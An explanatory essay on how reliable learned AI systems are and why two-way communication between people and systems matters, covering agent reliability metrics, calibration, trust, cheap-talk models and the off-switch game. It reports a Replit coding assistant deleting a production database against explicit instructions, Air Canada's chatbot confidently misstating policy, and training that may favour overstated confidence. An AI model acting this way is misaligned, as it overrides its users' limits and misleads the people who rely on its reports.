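# Reliable AI and two-way communication between people and learned systems

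## What do reliability, communication and trust mean for a learned system?

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include image classifiers, chatbots and software agents that book flights or edit code. Developers can measure how often such a system succeeds, but nobody has specified what it will do in a new case. Several researchers argue that people can rely on a learned system only if communication is two-way, meaning that people can convey what they want and receive a truthful account of what the system does, how sure it is and why. Judging that argument requires defining reliability, confidence, trust and reliance, which have technical senses that sometimes differ between research fields.

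### Learned and programmed systems

If a payroll program pays an employee twice, a programmer can find the line at fault. She can also read the code beforehand and work out how it will handle someone who changes jobs mid-month. Training doesn't produce anything she could read this way. In *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, an interview with the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, Marquart (2018) describes how an algorithm finds patterns in data from past experience, and how those patterns determine what the system does next. Bad examples in the data can corrupt the result. Liang's group has worked on influence functions, which trace how a single training example affects the prediction on a particular new input. This provides a little of the understanding a programmer gets from reading code, but only for one prediction at a time.

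Learned systems differ from hand-written programs in degree, since large hand-written programs also surprise their programmers. But we rely almost entirely on tests to judge a learned system, and a good test result leaves many questions unanswered. Liang worries that a self-driving system could do well on validation tests without learning the human values behind the answers the tests reward. It may also meet conditions that no test included, such as a natural disaster.

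Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, name three assumptions that must hold before a test result can justify confidence about future cases. The test data must represent the real process and be correctly labeled. That process must not change much afterwards. The score must measure what the user cares about, so that a system without that quality cannot pass.

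Each of these fails in practice, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service requests, had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Drift is routine because companies migrate databases and change data formats after testing. To show the problem with the score, they imagine two file-management agents that get the same accuracy rating because both succeed on 80% of tasks, even though one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

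### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

"What is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" Liang asked Marquart. Part of the problem is that 80% can describe very different systems. Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, but an erratic one succeeds in 80% of runs on every task, while a steady one always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If someone gives the erratic agent one task three times, the chance that all three runs succeed is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, if the runs are independent). The steady agent's result on a given task never changes, so its user soon learns which tasks not to give it.

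Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, turn this difference into a number they call outcome consistency. For each task, take the success rate $p$ over repeated runs, compute $(2p-1)^2$, and average over the tasks. The erratic agent scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. The steady agent scores 1, because $p$ is either 1 or 0 on every task. (With only a handful of runs per task the measure flatters erratic agents somewhat. Over five runs, an agent with a true rate of 80% would score about 0.49 on average.)

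Which of the two agents is better depends on whether anybody can check the answer. A user who can recognise a correct result and try again will get one from the erratic agent within three attempts 99% of the time, but from the steady agent only 80% of the time, however many attempts they make. A second attempt doesn't help when the action takes effect at once, as with a refund or a deleted file.

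Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the Princeton framework. The group chose them by looking at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control judge their equipment, and found the same four concerns recurring under different names.

| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | What the measures compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under the same conditions | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs |
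| Robustness | Keeps working when conditions change but the task does not | Accuracy under tool failures, altered data formats and reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Gives usable signs of when it is likely to fail | Stated confidence against actual success |
| Safety | Keeps the harm of its failures within bounds | How often it breaks a rule, and how bad the breaches are |

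Reliability engineers have an older, stricter definition of reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton group does not claim to replace this definition, but argues that no part of it is fixed for an agent. It is unclear what counts as a failure when an agent reaches the right outcome by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the web pages and requests an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. The group offers measures that people can compute today, while the field works out a formal definition.

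The framework's overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that does something catastrophic in one task out of a hundred still gets 0.99. Averaging that score with the others would hide such failures, so the group reasonably treats safety as a separate hard constraint. "Safety" here covers only the damage from failures at legitimate work, not deliberate attacks or whether the agent has the right goals. The group acknowledges that an agent could score well on everything and still pursue something its user never wanted.

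Outcome consistency is only roughly independent of accuracy, although they describe the measures as independent of it. An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1, and an agent with 95% accuracy cannot score below 0.81, however erratic it is. So when a weak model looks as consistent as a strong one, part of the reason may be that it fails the same tasks every time.

### Confidence, and cases that raise no doubt

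Predictability is the most direct link between reliability and communication. An agent's stated confidence can help a person in two ways, and it can do one well and the other badly.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and subtract the weighted average of these gaps from 1. Their example of bad calibration is a code-review agent whose warnings automatically block a change when its confidence exceeds 85%. If the warnings it gives with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the rule stalls dozens of legitimate changes.

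Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To score it, we pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence. A perfect ranking scores 1, and confidence that carries no information scores about 0.5.

Suppose a code reviewer is right 70% of the time and attaches a confidence of 70% to every verdict. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which verdicts to check. Now suppose it gives 95% to its right verdicts and 30% to its wrong ones. Its calibration score falls from 1 to 0.875, because the 95% verdicts are always right and the 30% verdicts are always wrong. But a team could now act on the high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to a person, without acting on a wrong one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which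 is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The Princeton group uses it as the overall measure of predictability and defines it as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. On this measure, the first reviewer scores 0.79 and the second scores 0.97.

Neither quality guarantees a warning in the individual case. In a conversation with Davey (2017) in *Explainable AI*, the computer scientist Dan Weld distinguishes known unknowns, where a system registers its own uncertainty, from unknown unknowns, where it is wrong and highly confident. His example is a classifier trained only on brown and black dogs, which may label a picture of a white dog "not a dog" with near certainty. Developers can program a system to ask for a person's help whenever its confidence drops, but here confidence stays high, so the system doesn't ask. Even a classifier that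 is well calibrated on average can make this error. If it is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, the other 5% could all be pictures of white dogs.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. For τ-bench, they used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors.

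Every agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. They produced five rewordings of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed field names and date formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, reviewed the records of the agents' actions and judged rule violations and their severity.

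Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though, as noted above, consistency can also mean failing every time. Across runs, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in varying order.

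Most models were robust to tool failures and changed data formats, but rewording the instruction did more damage, which the group calls counterintuitive. The effect varied widely between models, and several did much worse on GAIA. The group's plausible explanation is that an airline system permits only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, while on the open web it can send the agent on a different search. Sensitivity to rewording is a problem for communication, because a person who rewords a request is still asking for the same thing.

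Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or fell on GAIA, so models became better at estimating their overall success rate without becoming consistently better at identifying the tasks they would fail. The plots for individual models are less encouraging. On τ-bench, the group describes all the agents as severely overconfident, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models, and finds that most models' confidence scores are uninformative about correctness. The two descriptions are compatible if calibration improved from a very low start. Anyone about to deploy such an agent should probably rely on the plots, though 26 tasks are not many for estimating a ranking.

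Safety improved more clearly. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the violations were mild. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common type of violation.

The overall score can hide much of this. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, gives an accuracy of 62.8%, a consistency of 0.61 and an overall reliability of 0.79 on one of the two benchmarks, and 79.5%, 0.84 and 0.89 on the other. The reliability scores are this high largely because robustness, at 0.95 and 0.97, raises the average.

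The findings may not generalize, because the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people use agents for, and the group tried only one scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) on each. Another scaffold might produce a different reliability profile. The language model that judged safety also has reliability problems of its own. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes one source of variation, so agents that run at higher temperatures may be less reliable than the study suggests. They measured confidence only by asking the agent afterwards, and defend this by arguing that ordinary users of commercial models have no other method.

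A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a model with 100% accuracy, but reply that models are far from that on realistic tasks. Their reply holds for the models and tasks they measured, but is weaker for any task where accuracy gets close to perfect. They also accept that some uses do not require consistency. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

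### Trust, warranted trust and reliance

Reliability is a property of the system, while trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system when doing so is risky. Jacovi and colleagues argue that the question of trust does not arise without risk, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about it. Reliance and trust usually occur together, but a person can have one without the other. A loan officer may follow a credit score she distrusts because her employer insists. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

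In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automated equipment, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour, though workload, self-confidence and time pressure also affect this process. Organisational researchers more often follow Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions and connects them by treating this willingness as the result of a person weighing her attitude against the risk she perceives. Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" in a different sense, only for dependence on things to which people ascribe no intentions, such as a stool.

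People can trust a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See, who cite both cases, call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities the calibration of trust. "Calibration" is also used for stated confidence, but here it describes the person's judgement.

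Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when it matches how the system behaves and is caused by the system's trustworthiness. If users trust an accurate model because of its attractive interface, their trust is correct, but it would stay the same if the model got worse. This suggests testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. The amount trust changes shows how much of it was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses "appropriate" for the match and "warranted" for the causal link, and notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The distinction matters more for learned systems than for products that never change, because the cause of users' trust determines whether it adjusts when an update changes the system.

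To describe trust, we also need to specify what the person trusts the system to do. Jacovi and colleagues call this the contract, and want developers to make it explicit. They quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, whose trust in his word processor depended on the document. He trusted it with simple documents but expected it to crash on long ones full of images.

On this view, trusting a model to be correct means having some way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so even an inaccurate model can be trusted in some cases. A credit-scoring model might be right only half the time but make most of its errors on one group of applicants. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can trust the model on the other applicants, although its accuracy has not changed.

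### What passes in each direction

Two-way communication could give people such a way, and could give the system a better idea of what they want. A request from τ-bench shows most of what people have to convey. A traveller's goal is to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May. She also sets limits, which are that the flight should be in economy and leave after 11 a.m., and that she does not want travel insurance. The airline has its own limits, such as requiring the agent to verify who is calling before it opens an account. If the agent picks a 9 a.m. departure, the traveller will want to correct it. During development, the same kind of feedback can become training data and change how the system treats later requests.

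The system also needs to ask her questions, because her request leaves things open, such as which of New York's airports will do. It can ask for permission too. Weld suggested to Davey that a system might carry out familiar actions freely but check with a person before following a clever plan built on a rarely used action. People also need to know how confident the system is, which includes being told "I don't know" when, in Liang's example, someone asks how many painkillers to take. They need its reasons as well. One research group trained a bird classifier along with a caption generator, so that a user who asks why the system identified a toucan can learn that it was because of the huge, colourful bill. Finally, people need reports of what the system has done, since an agent may book, pay or delete things while nobody is watching.

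Communication between people and learned systems can fail in either direction. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. In the other direction, Air Canada's chatbot falsely told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket because of that answer, Air Canada refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him damages.

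## Why would reliability depend on people and systems being able to communicate?

Communication failed in the Replit and Air Canada cases, but that doesn't show that reliability depends on communication. Each company could have responded by building a better system and testing it more thoroughly, though several researchers think this would not be enough.

### The argument

No single researcher sets out the whole argument, but their separate points combine as follows:

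1. People know what they want from a system but cannot specify all of it in advance.
2. The system carries information about its own behaviour that people lack.
3. Tests cover only some of the conditions the system will meet.
4. So mistakes on either side will persist unless people and the system can inform and correct each other.

The flight request from τ-bench shows why people can't specify everything. The traveller set several limits, but she might not have mentioned that a route with two overnight stops would be useless to her, because it didn't occur to her that anyone would offer one. She would still reject it immediately. Weld told Davey that, in general, a system will find ways of achieving its objective that differ from what people had in mind.

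The way developers convey goals adds to the difficulty. They mostly train systems with numerical rewards, or with labels that give the correct action at each step. The AI researcher Khanh Nguyen (2023) argues in *Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?* that these signals are too narrow to express complex, abstract wishes that people can easily put into words. They can also leave the teacher's intentions ambiguous.

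A system can carry information about its own behaviour without having insight into itself. An image classifier typically computes a score for every label before it outputs the highest-scoring one, so a user who sees only that label can't tell a near tie from a clear win. Weld compares the missing communication to teaching. A Go instructor can challenge a student's move, hear the explanation and learn where the student's understanding stops. Nobody could do this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. Weld wants people to be able to discuss with a system what it has learned, find mistakes in its reasoning and correct them. He worries about doctors using diagnostic software that they didn't train and that can't report its problems to them.

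Liang values simulations for testing because they allow controlled experiments and quick repetition, but he told Marquart that "there is no substitute for applying it to real life". If he is right, some mistakes will first appear in use, and users will be best placed to notice them. Their observations can improve the system only if they have a way to report them.

The conclusion is stronger than these premises support. Developers can correct many mistakes without a message from the system, by counting its failures and retraining it. They can also confine it to conditions they have tested. To reach the conclusion, one must also show that these remedies leave mistakes that communication would catch.

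### What to do with an 80% reliable system

Liang's question about the 80% reliable system is a practical test of the argument. Suppose an accountant asks a system 100 tax questions and it gets 20 wrong. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, she must either check all 100 or accept the 20 errors.

Now suppose the system flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers as doubtful, along with 8 of the 80 right ones. She checks those 23 and corrects the 15 errors. Of the 77 unflagged answers, 5 are wrong, an error rate of 6.5%. The system's accuracy hasn't changed, but she can now use most of its answers with about a third of the original risk of error.

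The benefit depends entirely on which answers the system flags.

| The 23 flagged answers | Wrong answers among the other 77 | Error rate among the other 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 wrong and 8 right | 5 | 6.5% |
| Chosen without regard to correctness | About 15 | 20% |
| All right | 20 | 26% |

If the flags are unrelated to correctness, she checks 23 answers and the rest are as risky as before. Flagging only right answers is worse than flagging none, because it draws her attention away from the errors.

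How well real systems flag their errors has to be measured, but Nguyen gives a reason to expect that they won't learn to do it by accident. Developers usually train agents on a dataset or in a simulator, freeze them, and test them on new tasks that they must complete alone. They then deploy the agent with the highest success rate. If such a test counted flagged answers as unfinished, the accountant's system would score 72%, because it flagged 8 correct answers. An otherwise identical system that never expressed doubt would score 80%, so the developers would choose it.

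Nguyen's description fits some tests less well now that τ-bench agents talk to simulated customers and the Princeton group scores stated confidence alongside success. But the obstacles Nguyen names are significant. Defining what an agent should maximise is much harder when feedback is ordinary language than when it is a number. Experiments with large numbers of real people are also expensive, and exposing them to an unfinished agent is risky.

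### The circle between messages and systems

A system's messages make it more reliable only if the messages are reliable too. This could make the argument circular, because people need truthful messages before they can rely on the system, but the messages come from the system they don't yet rely on. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) raises this problem for explanations. Someone who uses an explanation to decide whether to trust a model must also decide whether to trust the explanation.

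This dependence is less circular than it looks, because a system can be worse at its task than at reporting doubt. The accountant's system gets a fifth of its answers wrong and still produces useful flags. She can test whether the flags are useful without trusting the system, by looking up the correct answers to 30 unflagged questions and counting the errors. She has roughly a 69% chance of finding two errors or fewer if the flags are as good as in the example, and about a 4% chance if they are worthless. (Both figures treat the 30 as a sample from a long run of similar questions.) Two errors or fewer would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the flags work.

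This check works because the correct answers come from outside the system being checked. Weld proposes building a second system that interacts with a trained one and learns where the trained one is likely to fail. That could find blind spots faster than a person would, but only if the second system doesn't share them. For example, if the only dogs in both systems' training data were brown or black, both may classify a white dog as something else.

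Philosophers of science have found the same problem in computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, describe a segregation simulation that starts from a random distribution. If the random-number generator is faulty, researchers can't trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain in which each source of reliability is itself reliable, and they leave open where the chain ends. For many everyday tasks, it can end with something people can check without the system's help, such as whether the airline has a booking in the traveller's name.

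### Messages when interests diverge

Independent checks matter most when the sender of a message gains from misleading the listener. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analysed a sender with private information and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In every equilibrium of this model, the sender's possible observations divide into ranges, and the message reveals only which range the observation falls in.

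Suppose a mechanic knows how long a repair will take, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 days. His customer must decide how many days of car hire to book. She wants to book exactly the length of the repair, but he wants her to book one day more to give him some slack. If she believed exact figures, he would add a day to each of them. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and eventually she could learn nothing from his figures.

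The mechanic can still report honestly using two vaguer messages, "short" for repairs under 3 days and "long" for the rest. She books the middle of each range, 1.5 days for "short" and 6.5 for "long". For a repair of exactly 3 days, he would like her to book 4. Both bookings miss that by 2.5 days, so he has no preference between the messages. He prefers "short" for any shorter repair and "long" for any longer one, so he has no reason to lie.

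How much he can convey depends on how far apart their wishes are. If he wanted only an extra tenth of a day, his messages could distinguish as many as seven ranges. If he wanted two and a half extra days or more, they would carry no information. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when interests are identical, but messages are no more informative than babbling when interests are exactly opposed.

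A learned system may have no interests in the human sense, but training can have a similar effect. If developers reward a model whenever users accept its answers, training may favour overstated confidence, although users would prefer an accurate figure. The company that deploys the system may also gain from a flattering account of it. For this reason, Shen treats trust in a model and trust in the people who deploy it as separate problems. Users may be worse off than the mechanic's customer, who knows what the mechanic wants and can allow for it, because most users don't know what a model's training rewarded.

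The mechanic can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such "cheap talk" with models in which the receiver can verify information, so the sender can withhold it but cannot lie. Independent checks bring a learned system closer to the second case. If an agent must attach the airline's own confirmation whenever it reports a booking, it cannot claim a booking it never made. A user who expects the confirmation can also treat its absence as a warning.

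### Is a good track record enough?

The main opposing view is that people can rely on a system because it has performed well, whether or not it can explain itself. Shen points out that doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients who at first check their pulse by hand gradually come to trust their pacemakers.

Shen describes three increasing levels of access a person can have to a model. At the first, the person knows only that the model exists and roughly what it takes in and puts out. At the second, they can also run it at will on any data they like, without seeing inside. At the third, they can also see how it reaches its outputs, which researchers call interpretability. Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither.

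His case for sufficiency follows almost directly from his definitions. Trusting a model means expecting it to fulfil a contract, in the sense Jacovi and colleagues gave the word, and anyone who can run the model on any task can measure whether it does. His case for necessity rests on experience with software. Programmers can trust a very simple program after reading it, but they test a complicated one no matter how carefully they have read it.

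Shen's objection is only to the claim that people need the system's reasons. A flag or a stated confidence is an output like any other, and a person who can run the system can test it, as the accountant did. Shen's view also requires people to communicate what they want, since his first recommendation is to define the contract clearly.

People can also learn much more about a model by running it at will than from its track record, because they can choose new cases rather than rely on the ones that happened to arise. Shen admits that this can take enormous effort. He also treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, and grants that this fits less well when people don't control the inputs. For example, they don't control the inputs to an agent that works on live web pages.

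Medicine provides a more practical version of the objection. The ethicist Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before they understood how it works, and that lithium's effect on mood is still unexplained. He argues that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his verdict that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some benefit that offsets the lost accuracy.

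They reply that an accurate diagnosis doesn't help a patient until a doctor interprets it and acts on it. Experts often reject good advice from an algorithm, especially if they find it opaque, so a less accurate model that doctors understand could lead to better health. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

Their reply shows that diagnostic accuracy is the wrong thing to record, but not that records are insufficient. Researchers could run a trial that compares the health of patients whose doctors used each system, and find the better system without anyone explaining either one. Explanations would then be valuable if they improved patients' health.

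Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, believe that a reliable system requires the people involved to have at least a basic understanding of how it works. But showing people a model's workings does not always help them catch its mistakes. In one of their experiments, people recruited online predicted apartment prices with the help of a model. All of them saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some could see the model's workings. Those who could were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, probably because they had too much information to take in.

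### Reliability as more than a record

Philosophers have developed the case for opaque systems into a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't follow the steps. In an example that Durán and Formanek borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a good espresso that a bad machine made by luck doesn't.

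But a history of successes and failures is only one of four sources of reliability they recognise. The others are expert knowledge, formal checks of the program and its results, and robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they agree.

Durán (2025) writes in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He means a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, if and when they occur. To show the danger of relying on a score, he uses the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from ID photographs. They had more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and Durán gives the network's accuracy as about 95%. To check that the network wasn't simply memorising, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels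 at random and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would produce.

Durán argues that none of this justifies believing that someone is a criminal because of his face. He adds that Wu and Zhang can't supply the missing justification by pointing to the features the network used, because that would justify an output by the same functions that produced it. This is the same circularity as the one between messages and systems, and here too Durán looks outside it for justification, to scientific knowledge, professional standards and criticism by other experts.

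### Where track records run out

A record describes a particular system under particular conditions, and both can change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives examples from hospitals. New record-keeping software may format the same information differently. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring a different pattern of disease. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to seek care for a rare condition.

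Developers can respond by updating the model, but the old record then describes a system that no longer exists. Aspirin doesn't have this problem, since its chemistry stays the same. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. She can't assume that the newer one is right, because new training data sometimes makes a model worse. He also cites research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates disrupted users' sense of when to rely on a system. The joint performance of people and system fell sharply and recovered only as users relearned how the system behaved. Explaining what an update had changed would help the doctor, but Hatherley finds serious limitations in every current way of doing so.

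Even under stable conditions, a doctor who disagrees with the system may not be able to tell from past performance which of them to trust. One may be more reliable across the whole population, and the other among local patients or people with a particular disease. Hatherley sees no obvious reason why one of these comparisons should always take priority.

Rare disasters are another problem, because ruling them out takes a very long test record. If a system fails in one case in a thousand, a tester who runs 3,000 cases still has about a 5% chance of seeing no failure. So it takes roughly 3,000 flawless runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and about three million to be as confident that it is below one in a million. This calculation holds only if the test cases resemble the cases in use, and they can't if the danger is a natural disaster unlike any before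 it. A system that stops and asks for help when conditions look unfamiliar might cope with a disaster nobody foresaw. But it must first detect that the conditions are unfamiliar, which the classifier that confidently rejects the white dog fails to do.

A system's track record is weakest as evidence about goals that nobody tested. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a project from the 1990s in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. One model consisted of rules that people could read, and the researchers noticed that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. Asthma actually raises the risk, so hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they tended to do well. The data recorded the good outcomes but not the care that led to them. A hospital that followed the model might have sent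 these patients home.

The model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and the mistake was to use it for a different decision. The faulty rule would have improved the model's score in a test on more data from the same hospitals, so a longer track record there would not have exposed the mismatch. The researchers found it by reading the model.

Shen concedes much of this. Interpretability helps, he writes, when people haven't fully specified the contract or have little data to test it on. Someone may see that a model is unfair before she can say which definition of fairness it violates. He also thinks explanations are better at revealing faults than at establishing that a system works. One image classifier relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, and anyone who learns this can predict that it will struggle with sauce in a jar. Learning that a model uses sensible features is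 much weaker evidence that it will succeed.

### Which premises survive

The premise that people can't fully specify what they want holds, and Shen's example of unfairness supports it. Testing also has limits, but they matter less for a pacemaker, which has one narrow job, than for an agent that works on the open web.

The premise that a system carries information people lack is true of most users but less so of developers, who can learn a good deal by running the system on cases they choose. Whoever receives it, a system's report about itself is only as reliable as the checks on it.

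The conclusion is too strong as a general claim. On a narrow, stable task where failures are easy to see, a good track record can be enough reason to rely on a system that doesn't explain itself. People still have to convey what they want, because nobody can record successes until someone has decided what counts as one. A track record is a weaker substitute for messages from the system when conditions change too fast for people to build one, or when nobody has tested the system on the goal that matters. Even then, a well-tested warning may be more useful than an explanation.

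Correction can also happen outside direct exchanges between a user and a system. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI systems, and treats public debate, expert criticism and stress-testing as some of the signs of a reliable process. These practices let outsiders challenge a claim of reliability and have it corrected, even if the system can't answer any questions about itself.

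## How well do systems find out what people want?

People have to tell even a well-tested system what they want, and they rarely say all of it. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves the goal, the context or the limits ambiguous or unstated. A learned system's usefulness depends a good deal on how it handles underspecified instructions.

### Why instructions leave things out

People leave things out because they seem obvious, or because they don't know the subject well enough to mention them. Lack of knowledge is a particular problem with research agents, since people often use them for unfamiliar subjects. These agents search the web and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked three junior researchers to use one for their own work over two weeks. Whenever an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question and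 tried again.

In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version contained information that the first lacked. In 45% of those pairs, the first question left out its scope, such as a period, place or population. In 37% it lacked the right technical term, and in 33% it lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Some questions lacked more than one of these. The sample is small and covers only questions that failed at first, so we can't use it to estimate how often instructions are incomplete. It is better evidence of what people add after they have seen a wrong answer.

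People don't always ask each other for the missing details either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models on recorded dialogues in which one person gives another instructions like "that but on the other side". The people receiving such instructions rarely asked what the words referred to. They assumed a meaning and acted on it, and sometimes had to clear up the ambiguity later. Language models sometimes asked straight away. How often people ask is therefore a doubtful standard for how often a system should, although guessing is sensible when a mistake is easy to undo.

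### Infer, look, ask or guess

The traveller in the τ-bench request didn't say which of New York's airports she would accept. The agent could infer from her past bookings that she prefers JFK, find the airport nearest the home address in her account, ask her, or guess.

Inferring and looking don't interrupt her, so they're preferable when they work. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI developed a way to find out when they do. The group took tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, deleted pieces of information, and ran agents on the shortened versions several times. It called a gap benign if the agents still succeeded every time, since they had evidently worked out what was missing, divergent if the outcomes varied and included some successes, and outcome-critical if the agents always failed.

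The group produced 233 shortened versions of office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign. But the group deliberately deleted details that looked important and hard to guess, so agents can probably handle a larger share of ordinary omissions.

In the other 18, deleting the detail had created a different, valid task. For example, Pu and colleagues take a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 and remove the ages. Nothing in "Find all users" suggests that a limit is missing, so an agent has no reason to ask about age. The group removed such cases from its benchmark, but users' own instructions can still contain them.

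### When asking pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the choice between acting and deferring as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or reject it. Disabling its off switch is one way of acting at once, so the same analysis covers a robot that lets someone switch it off and an agent that asks for permission.

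In an example with invented numbers, an agent rebooking a trip finds an old reservation that it could cancel for a refund. The agent estimates a 0.6 probability that the traveller has forgotten the reservation, in which case cancelling is worth 10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she is keeping it on purpose, in which case cancelling is worth −20.

| Choice | Expected value to the traveller |
|---|---|
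| Cancel without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask someone who knows | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, less the cost of asking |

Asking is the best choice as long as the burden on her is less than 6. She allows the cancellation only when it would help her, so the agent keeps the gain and avoids the loss.

People also give wrong answers. She may misread the question, or forget why she made the reservation. If she errs with probability $e$ in either case, and the question itself costs nothing, asking is worth

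$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 20 \times e = 6 - 14e.$$

This falls to zero when $e$ is 6/14, or about 0.43, and above that the agent should leave the reservation alone. If the interruption leaves her worse off by 1, the limit drops to about 0.36.

The agent's confidence matters even more. Suppose it is 95% sure that she has forgotten the reservation. Cancelling is now worth 8.5 on average, and asking her would be worth 9.5 if she never erred. An interruption that took away 1 would cancel out the benefit of asking. Even if interrupting her did no harm, the agent would do better to cancel without asking if she erred more than about 9.5% of the time.

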